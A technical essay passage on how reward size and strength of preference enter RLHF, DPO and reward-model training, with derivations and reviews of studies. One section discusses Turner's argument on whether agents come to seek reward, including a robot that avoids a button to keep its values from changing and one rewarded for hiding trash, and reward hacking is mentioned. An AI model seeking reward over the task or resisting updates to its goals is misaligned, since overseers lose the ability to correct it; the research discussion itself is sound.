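With β = 0.1, the model is trained to multiply its odds of giving the better response over the worse one by 2.7 if the price is 0.1, and by 20 if the price is 0.3. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the same difference of logarithms but has no wᵢ, so it treats a medical correction the same way as a better turn of phrase. In Whitfill and Slocum's experiments, training on prices did better on substantive improvements and worse on stylistic ones.

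The method assumes that utility is linear in money, which economists call quasi-linear. A person's total utility is then the value of the response plus the money they have left, so $5 is always worth five times as much as $1. This is reasonable for small sums but not for large ones. Suppose a rater has $200 to spend and logarithmic utility for money. If they would pay $19 for one improvement, they would pay $126 for another that they value ten times as much. The second price is only 6.6 times the first, so training on these prices would underrate the more important improvement.

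The assumption also has to hold for gambles. A language model is a gamble over responses, so the reward in the theorem reflects attitudes to risk. The price someone would pay for a guaranteed improvement may not reflect those attitudes, so Dyer and Sarin's distinction between strength of preference and utility applies here too.

### Nobody paid

The raters said what they would pay but didn't have to pay it. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, which economists often use to get honest prices. The buyer states a price, and the experimenter then draws one at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the buyer must buy at the drawn price; otherwise they can't buy. The stated price affects whether they buy but not what they pay, so they do best to state the most they would really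 pay. The lottery would be hard to run for language model responses, since a rater has little use for the answer to a stranger's medical question.

Whitfill and Slocum defend hypothetical prices by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, in which Murphy, Allen and colleagues collected 83 comparisons of stated and actual payments from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual price was 1.35, though a few extreme cases raised the mean to 2.60. If every stated price were 1.35 times the actual one, the error would do no harm, because it would only change the scale.

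But Murphy and colleagues also found that the overstatement grew with the amount. By their estimates, people who said $10 would pay about $10, while people who said $32.50 would pay only half of that. Judged by the stated amounts, the second improvement is 3.25 times as valuable as the first, but by what people would pay, it is worth only about 1.6 times as much. Overstatement therefore exaggerates large gaps, while the falling value of money compresses them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The estimates compare averages across different studies and were sensitive to the statistical model, so they may not apply to a single rater's answers.

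Other reviews disagree about the size of the problem. Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average overstatement of only 21% for consumer goods, and weak evidence that the overstatement rises with a product's value. They also found that direct questions, like the ones Whitfill and Slocum used, were more accurate than prices inferred from choices among products. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports that hypothetical prices were on average 3.2 times the real ones.

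### Noise, ratings and personal scales

People are not very consistent about either the direction or the strength of their preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants to judge 75 comparisons twice. Participants who had called a response "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, against 58.6% for "slightly better". Stated strength therefore carried some information, but even strong preferences changed more than a quarter of the time. Whitfill and Slocum's raters agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

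*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports that users found it slightly harder to mark the strength of their preference on a scale than to choose between two behaviours or answer "about equal", although the scale gave better results overall.

A simpler way to measure strength of preference would be to ask for ratings from 1 to 5, known as Likert ratings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object that these ratings are ordinal, so Stevens's warning about unequal steps applies to their averages. Even if the steps are equal, rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose a rater rounds utilities up to the next whole number. A model whose two responses are worth 3.0 each gets an average rating of 3, while a model whose responses are worth 2.1 and 3.1 gets 3.5, even though its average utility is 0.4 lower.

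Finer scales avoid the rounding, but two raters may still use them differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, one may stay below 10 and another above 90. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof that the ratings become comparable if all raters agree on the best and worst outcomes and give them the same two numbers. That may be possible in translation, where raters can see a correct and an incorrect version, but it is hardly possible for stories. Money gives everyone the same unit, but a dollar means less to a rich rater than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each rater's prices by that rater's standard deviation. However, their uniqueness result only allows all prompts to be rescaled by the same multiple, and because their raters priced different prompts, the division can rescale some prompts more than others.

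Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that scores can contain usable information beyond the ranking even when raters use different scales, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse 0.8, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reviewer scores one paper, assigned at random. Nobody has scored both papers, so there is no ranking to use, and always picking the paper with the higher score is right exactly half the time.

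Wang and Shah instead pick the paper with the higher score with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores. The better paper scores 0.8 higher when the lenient reviewer has it and 0.5 lower when the strict reviewer does. With one of their suggested formulas, the rule picks the better paper 72% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second, or 53% overall. It beats guessing for any two reviewers who each score better papers higher, because if the worse paper scores higher under one assignment, the better paper scores higher by a larger margin under the other. The gain here is small, and Wang and Shah warn that people who rush through short tasks may give scores that don't match their own rankings.

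Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also object that preferences can violate the independence axiom, which Whitfill and Slocum need in order to add up rewards across prompts. Better measurement would not solve this problem. For example, a company might prefer one chatbot to another when neither ever produces offensive text. If both began to produce it equally often, the company might find both unusable and stop caring which it had. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest showing people a fixed number of outputs from each system and asking how likely they are to prefer one system to the other. In a test on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, this method recovered all five of the preferences they expected, while average Likert ratings recovered two.

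People can also rank improvements without putting a number on them. If someone says that going from C to B is a bigger improvement than from B to A, then B lies in the upper half of the range between C and A, and further questions can narrow down its position. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings determine utility up to a linear transformation.

To avoid asking extra questions, the method infers the ranking from other signals, such as how quickly a person chose, since faster choices often indicate stronger preferences. Some people choose faster than others, so it ranks comparisons only within similar groups, such as those made by the same person. In simulations with known utilities, it performed as well as the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data. But response times may have the same weakness as choice frequencies, because a reader can spot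 a glaring spelling mistake faster than a wrong dose of a drug, even though the wrong dose matters more.

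## The view that reward size is a setting of the training algorithm

A rater who states prices in cents instead of dollars expresses the same preferences, but a developer who trains on those prices gets rewards 100 times as large. On the fifth view, the factor of 100 is a property of the training program and doesn't reflect what the rater values. It determines how much each update changes the policy, and the developer can cancel its effect by changing another setting.

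The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also leaves the unit of utility arbitrary. But a training program has to use some unit, and the choice can affect the result.

### Doubling the reward doubles the step

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use to train language models. After each response, it changes the model's parameters θ as follows:

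$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here η is the learning rate, r is the reward and b is the baseline. The baseline is an average of rewards, so doubling every reward doubles the advantage r − b. Since the advantage and the learning rate enter the update only as a product, this changes the parameters exactly as doubling the learning rate would.

Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and its only parameter is the log-odds of choosing the better one. If p is the probability of choosing the better response and η is the learning rate, the average update is ηp(1 − p) times the difference in reward. With η = 0.1, a policy that starts at 50% needs about 1,080 average updates to reach 99%. Doubling the rewards to 2 and 0 reduces this to about 540, and then halving the learning rate brings it back to about 1,080.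 In all three cases, the policy approaches always choosing the better response.

The size of the reward therefore affects how fast this policy changes but not where it ends up. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn (2023) attribute this to one kind of reward being able to update a network any number of times. They propose subtracting the predicted value of the chosen action, instead of the average value of all actions, from the chosen action's return. The updates then stop once the prediction is accurate.

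In an example of a choice between pizza and cookies, the policy settles at 27% pizza and 73% cookies instead of always choosing cookies. A reward gap of 1 would produce these probabilities if rewards were log-odds, so the size of a reward would have a lasting effect under this rule. With neural networks, the policy did not collapse onto one action, but it was unclear whether it would converge.

### Why Adam nearly cancels a constant multiple

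Schaul and colleagues point out in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) that in a simple agent trained by plain gradient descent, rescaling the rewards, the errors, the gradients or the updates often has the same effect. Most real agents have components that break this equivalence. One is gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient. If the cap is 1, multiplying a gradient of length 0.4 by 5 makes the step only 2.5 times as long.

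Another is Adam, a very common optimiser. It keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}.$$

Multiplying every gradient by 10 multiplies both m and √v by 10, so the ratio stays almost the same. *Unit Scaling* (2023) credits this observation to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who introduced Adam, and notes that the cancellation is exact when ε = 0 and the multiple is constant throughout training. In practice, ε is a value such as 10⁻⁸ that prevents division by zero. Multiplying a steady gradient of 0.01 by 10 changes the step by about one part in a million, but multiplying a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸ by 10 raises the step from 0.5η to 0.91η.

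With Adam, doubling the learning rate still doubles the step, but doubling the rewards barely changes it. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly suggests dividing the learning rate by the length of the gradient in plain gradient descent, but considers this unnecessary with Adam.

Changing the multiple during training does affect Adam's steps, because m adapts faster than v. With Adam's usual settings, if a steady gradient suddenly becomes ten times as large, the steps grow to nearly five times their normal size within ten updates and later shrink back.

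### When the gradient has several terms

Adam cancels out a constant factor that multiplies the whole gradient, but the reward often supplies only part of the gradient. Suppose that for some parameter, the reward term contributes 1 to the gradient and a KL penalty contributes −0.8. The sum is 0.2, so Adam raises the parameter. If the developer halves the rewards, the sum becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and Adam lowers the parameter.

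Some algorithms add an entropy bonus, which pays the policy for keeping its choices varied. The same problem arises, because an entropy bonus is closely related to a KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = H(\pi) + \sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi_0(a),$$

where H is the entropy. If the reference policy π₀ gives every action the same probability, the last term is constant, so penalising KL divergence and rewarding entropy amount to the same thing. To keep the balance when multiplying the rewards by c, a developer also has to multiply the weight of the entropy bonus by c.

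Many agents also train a value network to predict returns, usually by minimising a squared error. *POISE* (2026) shows that for one such algorithm, multiplying both the rewards and the predictions by c multiplies this loss by c². So if the policy and the value network share parameters, making rewards ten times as large can make the value term 100 times as large but the policy term only ten times as large.

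Separate networks don't fully solve the problem. A value network's predictions usually start near zero, so they have to move 100 times as far if typical returns are 100 instead of 1, but Adam's steps don't get any larger. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) suggests that a mismatch with the initial predictions may be why multiplying rewards by a constant matters so much in some simulated walking tasks. Methods such as Pop-Art rescale the value network's targets during training.

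### The best policy under a KL penalty

For language models, the most important extra term is the KL penalty. The formula for the best policy under this penalty shows exactly how it interacts with the size of the reward. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

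Since r = β log e^(r/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Replacing the denominator with Zπ\* gives

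$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the same result by calculus. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty, r − β log(π/π_ref), must be equal for all responses. Otherwise, moving some probability to a response with a higher value would raise the objective.

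Now multiply every reward by c. The exponent becomes cr/β, which is the same as r divided by β/c. Multiplying the rewards by c therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by c. We can also see this from the objective itself:

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

The factor c outside the brackets multiplies the whole gradient, so Adam nearly cancels it. With Adam, the two changes lead to almost the same policy throughout training. With plain gradient descent, a developer who divides β by c must also multiply the learning rate by c to get the same policy at each step.

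Some researchers weight the reward instead of the KL divergence. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) multiplies the reward by β, so a larger β in that paper corresponds to a smaller β here.

### What a gap in reward buys

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses. The table shows the best policy for four combinations of rewards and β.

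| Rewards | β | Odds of the better response | Probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 5 and 0 | 1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.2 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |

We can check the first row against Zhao's condition. The better response has a reward of 1 and a penalty of log(0.73/0.5) ≈ 0.38, which leaves 0.62. The worse response has a reward of 0 and a penalty of log(0.27/0.5) ≈ −0.62, which also leaves 0.62.

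For any two responses, the formula for π\* gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

A gap of β in reward therefore adds one to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. How much this changes behaviour depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives the better of two responses only 1% of the time, a gap of 5β raises that response's odds from 1:99 to about 1.5:1, so the trained model gives it 60% of the time.

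Bradley–Terry scores have a unit, since a gap of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time. With β = 1 and a reference model that is indifferent between the two responses, the trained model gives the better one exactly as often as people choose it. With β = 0.2, the same gap leads the model to give the better one 99.3% of the time. This is a strong argument for the fifth view, because the developer, rather than the people who compared the responses, chooses β and so determines how a measured gap translates into behaviour.

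Developers sometimes let the software choose β. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), they often adjust it during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. In the first row of the table, the divergence is about 0.11. If that is the target and someone multiplies the rewards by 5, the software raises β to 5, and the figure for the best policy is again 73%.

Other developers leave out the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent projects have done so for rewards based on fixed rules, such as whether an answer is correct. Without the penalty, there is no β to give the reward a unit. The best policy always gives a highest-scoring response, and how close the model gets to that policy depends on how long and how fast the developer trains it.

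The number we multiply rewards by can still matter a great deal to users. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones, and a language model that cannot reproduce π\* exactly. Suppose training can produce only two models. The first gives valid answers 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference model. The second gives valid answers 99% of the time but has a divergence of 6 because it repeats a few safe answers. With β = 0.1, the first model scores higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.39. If we multiply the rewards by 100, the second scores higher, at 98.4 compared with 94.9.

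*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* therefore predicts that a small β, or equivalently a large reward, pushes models towards a few valid answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that under a KL penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every response the reference model might give. But that probability can be negligible. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 50β, the worse one appears about once in 5 × 10²¹ responses.

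### Turner's argument that reward is not a goal

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, took this view further in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that agents trained by policy gradients probably won't come to want reward above all else. He also argued that their reward is not a kind of utility, because its function in training is to strengthen or weaken whatever produced the behaviour, not to express how good an outcome is.

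In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it has no obvious reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek it. A robot that cares about clean rooms might avoid the button, since pressing it could change what the robot cares about.

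Turner's view is compatible with theorems showing that some algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return, because these theorems typically assume that the agent tries every action in every state many times. Turner gives the example of a person who hears that a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding. Under the theorems' conditions, the person would eventually travel there and take it, but real people can decline to try it. An agent trained by policy gradients likewise learns nothing from a reward it never receives, even a reward of a million.

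Another argument for expecting agents to want reward is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who care mainly about spreading their genes. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in a room, training that selects for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

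### Replies to Turner

One objection in the discussion that followed the essay was that reward and task completion rarely coincide perfectly. If a trainer sometimes rewards a robot for hiding trash under a rug, a policy that aims at reward would earn more than one that aims at a clean room, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Turner's defenders answer that the robot may care about clean rooms before it discovers this option, and may then avoid the experiences that would change what it cares about.

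A second reply concerns the kind of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disputed Turner's claim, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do aim at reward. The clearest cases are agents that search through plans and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts that a system aims at reward if most of its decisions come from such a search, and he later added a note limiting the essay's analysis to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment.

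Turner had argued that early in training, an agent has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. The essay also did not anticipate that language models would have read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 Turner withdrew the argument and called reward-seeking more likely than it had seemed in 2022, but still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce it spontaneously.

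A reviewer of Turner's essay concedes that it may go "a bit too far", but defends its basic point that nobody can establish what a trained agent wants from the definition of reward alone. That point seems right, but the sizes of rewards can still express what the designer values. On average, a policy-gradient update points in the direction in which expected return rises fastest. If putting away trash gives a reward of 3, washing a dish gives a reward of 1 and the robot has time for only one task, the updates favour putting away trash, whether or not the robot thinks about reward. A designer who considers that task three times as important can use these numbers to express that.

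### Ratios that no setting can absorb

If the developer doubles both of the robot's rewards, the updates still favour trash, and adjusting the learning rate or β can undo the change. But raising only the reward for dishes from 1 to 4 makes the updates favour dishes. No learning rate or β can reverse this, because each is a positive number that applies equally to all rewards.

The same is true of gambles. An agent choosing between a sure reward of 0.6 and an even chance of 1 or 0 takes the sure reward. If the developer squares the rewards, the agent gambles instead, and it still gambles if the developer then multiplies the squared rewards by any positive number.

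Changing the ratios can matter even when the preference order stays the same. Suppose the reference model gives three responses with equal probability, and β = 1 unless the table states otherwise.

| Rewards | Best response | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3, 1, 0 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 2, 1, 0 with β = 0.545 | 84% | 13% | 2% |

Lowering β to 0.545 raises the best response's probability to 84%, as in the second row, but the other two probabilities don't match that row. At any β, the two gaps between rewards of 2, 1 and 0 add equal amounts to the log-odds, whereas with rewards of 3, 1 and 0 the first gap adds twice as much as the second.

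A developer can also change ratios by accident. Ackermann and colleagues describe rewards for mathematics that add a term for a correct answer to a term for the required format. Multiplying both terms by 10 is equivalent to dividing β by 10, but multiplying only the format term changes how much correctness the model should give up for good formatting. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which scales each prompt's rewards by a different amount, so no single β can undo it.

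## Do reward-model scores track how strongly people prefer an answer?

Changing the learning rate or β cannot correct a wrong ratio between two reward gaps, so a reward model has to learn these ratios from the human data. A Bradley–Terry model infers them from how reliably people agree on which answer is better. Whitfill and Slocum object that a corrected typo and a corrected drug dose can therefore get the same gap. The scores track strength of preference only if people agree more about the things that matter more to them.

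To some extent they do. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked this in HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several raters mark which response is better and by how much, from 1 (slightly) to 3 (much). They excluded one rater at a time and kept the cases in which all the others had chosen the same response. When the others rated the difference at 1 to 1.5 on average, the excluded rater agreed with them 96.35% of the time. When the average was above 1.5, the excluded rater agreed in all 3,929 cases. Agreement rises with stated strength, but because it is already 100% above 1.5, it can't be used to distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one.

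### Unanimous choices have no finite gap

If the same response always wins, no finite score gap minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. It is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.002 at 6, and it keeps falling as the gap grows.

Each training step widens the gap Δ in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), the probability the model still gives to the wrong choice, which shrinks but never reaches zero. If each step adds this amount and nothing else affects the two scores, the gap is about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000. Its size then depends on how long the developer trained, and it is the same for the typo as for the drug dose.

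Most pairs have only one label, which by itself puts no limit on the gap between the two scores. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this to a classifier that becomes overconfident because it can separate its training examples perfectly. In practice the gaps stay finite because a neural network cannot set each score independently. It gives similar responses similar scores, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gaps. The gap for a pair then reflects agreement across all the comparisons that the network treats as similar.

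In 2023, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out that when one response always wins, DPO's loss is lowest if the model never gives the other, however large β is. The KL penalty then fails to keep the model close to the reference model. Their alternative, IPO, minimizes the squared distance between the reward gap and a fixed target, so the gap for a unanimous pair stops growing at the target. But the target is the same for every such pair, so the typo and the drug dose still end up with equal gaps.

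### Prices against choices

The most direct test so far comes from the money-based method in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Whitfill and Slocum released their raters' prices as a dataset called CardinalPrefs, and drew two example pairs at random, one from the high values and one from the low. In the first, worth 6.34, the question was about common data structures and the rejected answer was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. In the second, worth 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", and the preferred one was more formal. The more valuable improvement is also the more obvious one, so choice frequencies would probably have ranked these two pairs correctly too.

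Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the overall distribution of prices should be logistic under the Bradley–Terry model, but that the real distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails. This argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of a single pair, and that assumption doesn't determine how gaps are distributed across different pairs.

Their next check is better. They trained one language model on the prices and another with ordinary DPO on the choices alone, then compared the gaps each model implied with raters' prices on new pairs. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on prices. If the prices had been pure noise, or if ordinary training had already recovered them, the two errors should have been similar. However, squared error penalises a wrong unit as well as wrong ratios, so a model whose gaps were all exactly twice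 the prices would score badly despite tracking them perfectly. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the training prices to the typical spread of Bradley–Terry gaps, which should reduce this problem, but reporting a correlation would have avoided it.

They then tested whether prices predict which whole model a person prefers. To make this feasible, they used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Training could change just one number, the share θ of the first model in a mixture of the two. If each model gives one fixed response to each prompt, every comparison involves the same quantity, L = β log(θ/(1 − θ)), which is positive when the first model has the larger share. Suppose the first model wins on two of the three prompts. DPO then minimises

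$$-2\log\sigma(L)-\log\sigma(-L),$$

which is lowest at σ(L) = 2/3, so it favours the first model. Training on prices minimises the sum of (L − wᵢ)², which is lowest when L equals the average price, counting a price as negative if the second model is better on that prompt. DPO therefore picks the model that wins on more prompts, and the price method picks the one whose improvements are worth more in total.

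The price method chose the model the rater preferred in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. In 12 of these, the rater was indifferent, so either choice counted as right. In the other 36, the price method was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is good evidence that adding up prices predicts people's overall preferences better than counting wins does. It is weaker evidence against reward models, because DPO was given only three labels and no similar comparisons that could show how strong each preference was. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

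### From a simulation to real training

In a second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the raters with a reward model and treated its scores as correct. They trained one 7-billion-parameter language model on pairs labelled with the exact gap in score, and another on the same pairs labelled only with the winner. The first model's gain in reward over the starting model was about 50% larger than the second's, and it did better after 2,000 steps than the second did after more than 14,000. The two were about equally accurate on pairs with small gaps, and the first model's advantage came from pairs with medium and large gaps. But the labels contained no errors, and the reward model that produced them also graded the results. The experiment shows how useful accurate gaps would be, but it didn't test whether people can supply them.

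The third experiment used the same training method with the raters' real prices. The first five rows below show the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favoured the response the rater preferred. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each improvement was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | Training on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
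| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. Most of the figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the first row to 50.0% against 65.0%, and at β = 0.25 both methods scored 34.0%, so differences of a few points may not mean much. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the price method won more than 1.5 times as often as DPO, but both models lost at least 94% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for these results.

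### Labels such as "slightly better"

Few developers collect prices, but many ask raters to mark a response as slightly better, better or much better. Researchers have built these labels into the loss in several ways. In the table below, m is a number and p is a probability assigned to each label, and ζₖ and ζₖ₊₁ are the lower and upper thresholds for label k.

| Method | Loss for a gap Δ | Best gap if the same label always recurs |
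|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −log σ(Δ) | none, grows without limit |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | none, grows without limit |
| Scaled loss | −m log σ(Δ) | none, grows without limit |
| Soft label | −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) | log[p/(1 − p)] |
| Ordinal regression | −log[σ(ζₖ₊₁ − Δ) − σ(ζₖ − Δ)] | midway between the two thresholds |

Meta introduced the margin, m, with its Llama 2 models in 2023. In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A pair marked "significantly better" then needs a score gap of 3 to reach the loss of 0.69 that a pair with no margin has at a gap of 0, so training pushes its two scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 a year later, reporting that it helped less as data grew.

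*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) proposed the scaled loss, which has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times in the data. When a pair has only one label, this changes how fast the reward gap grows but not where it stops. The scaled loss matters mainly when labels conflict. If 70 raters mark response A as much better and 30 mark B as slightly better, the Bradley–Terry loss gives a gap of log(70/30) ≈ 0.85, while the scaled loss gives log(210/30) ≈ 1.95.

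They compared the losses on 6,766 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the ordinary and margin losses both reached 91.5% and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. When they started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the ordinary loss reached 92.7%, the margin loss 93.0% and the scaled loss 93.7%.

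Raters' agreement on which answer was better and by how much was only 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed pairs whose judgements varied widely or had an average that rounded to zero. Such cleaning also removes many of the disagreements from which a Bradley–Terry model would infer the size of the gap between two answers.

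### Learning where the labels lie

The numbers in the margin, scaled and soft-label methods are the developer's guesses. With soft labels, for example, probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 fix the best score gaps at 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 before anyone has looked at the data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method, to learn from the data where each label falls on the score scale. The method assumes that a rater perceives the gap with some noise and chooses a label according to which thresholds the perceived gap has passed.

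Suppose "slightly better" starts at a gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3. For a true gap of 2, the probability of "better" is σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.5 − 2) ≈ 0.35. The other probabilities are 0.27 for "much better", 0.20 for "slightly better", 0.11 for a tie and 0.08 for a preference in the other direction. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together.

Ordinal regression only partly solves the problem of unbounded gaps. The top label has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(Δ − ζ), which is the margin loss with a learned margin. Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if every training pair falls between the right thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large thresholds, and the size of this penalty helps determine the unit.

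They tested the method on all six combinations of three language models and two datasets. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in three of the six on RewardBench and in four on RM-Bench, a similar benchmark. The margin, scaled or soft-label loss did best in most of the others, so the advantage is modest.

On a test set with seven possible labels, from "much worse" to "much better", ordinal regression predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also took reward models trained with the three older methods, froze their scores and fitted thresholds to them afterwards. The best of these came within one level only 48.7% of the time. Calling every pair a tie would come within one level about 55% of the time, based on the label proportions that Wang and colleagues report for this dataset. A reward model can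 therefore do well on benchmarks that test the order of answers while its scores track stated strength poorly, even when it was trained on strength labels.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their reward model misranked a RewardBench pair, it scored the worse answer higher by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Part of this difference may come from the scale of the scores, because the penalty on thresholds holds all of their model's scores down, while only the length of training limits the Bradley–Terry gaps. Dividing each model's errors by its typical gap would have shown how much of the improvement remained after adjusting for scale.

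In another test, they randomly moved labels by one level in up to 100% of the training data. The RewardBench average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. They interpret this as robustness, but it also suggests that such benchmarks can hardly detect whether the gaps between scores are right.

### A different scale for each prompt

All these methods assume that raters are equally noisy on every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues drop this assumption. If q is the noise on a prompt, raters choose the better response with probability σ(Δ/q), so their choices determine only the ratio of the gap Δ to the noise. A gap of 1 on a clear question gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 5 on a confusing question with five times the noise.

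Their method trains a language model with DPO, adding a margin m of 1, 2 or 3 for the strength label and a learned scale q for each prompt. They tried two ways of combining them:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{q}-m\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta-m}{q}\right).$$

In the first version, the gap must be larger on a noisy prompt to clear the margin. In the second, the required gap is always m, and q only changes how steeply the loss rises when the gap falls short. If Δ = 2, m = 1 and q = 2, the number inside σ is 0 in the first version and 0.5 in the second.

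A separate reward model compared the results with ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. For a model with 8 billion parameters, margins alone won 54.75% of the comparisons, and the second formula won 55.81%. Dividing each response's implied reward by its length gave win rates of 56.56% with a constant scale and 65.31% with a learned one. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compared responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rates after correction for length were 16.39% for DPO, 17.83% for the length-divided version with a constant scale, and 21.62% for the one with a learned scale. These figures come from single training runs.

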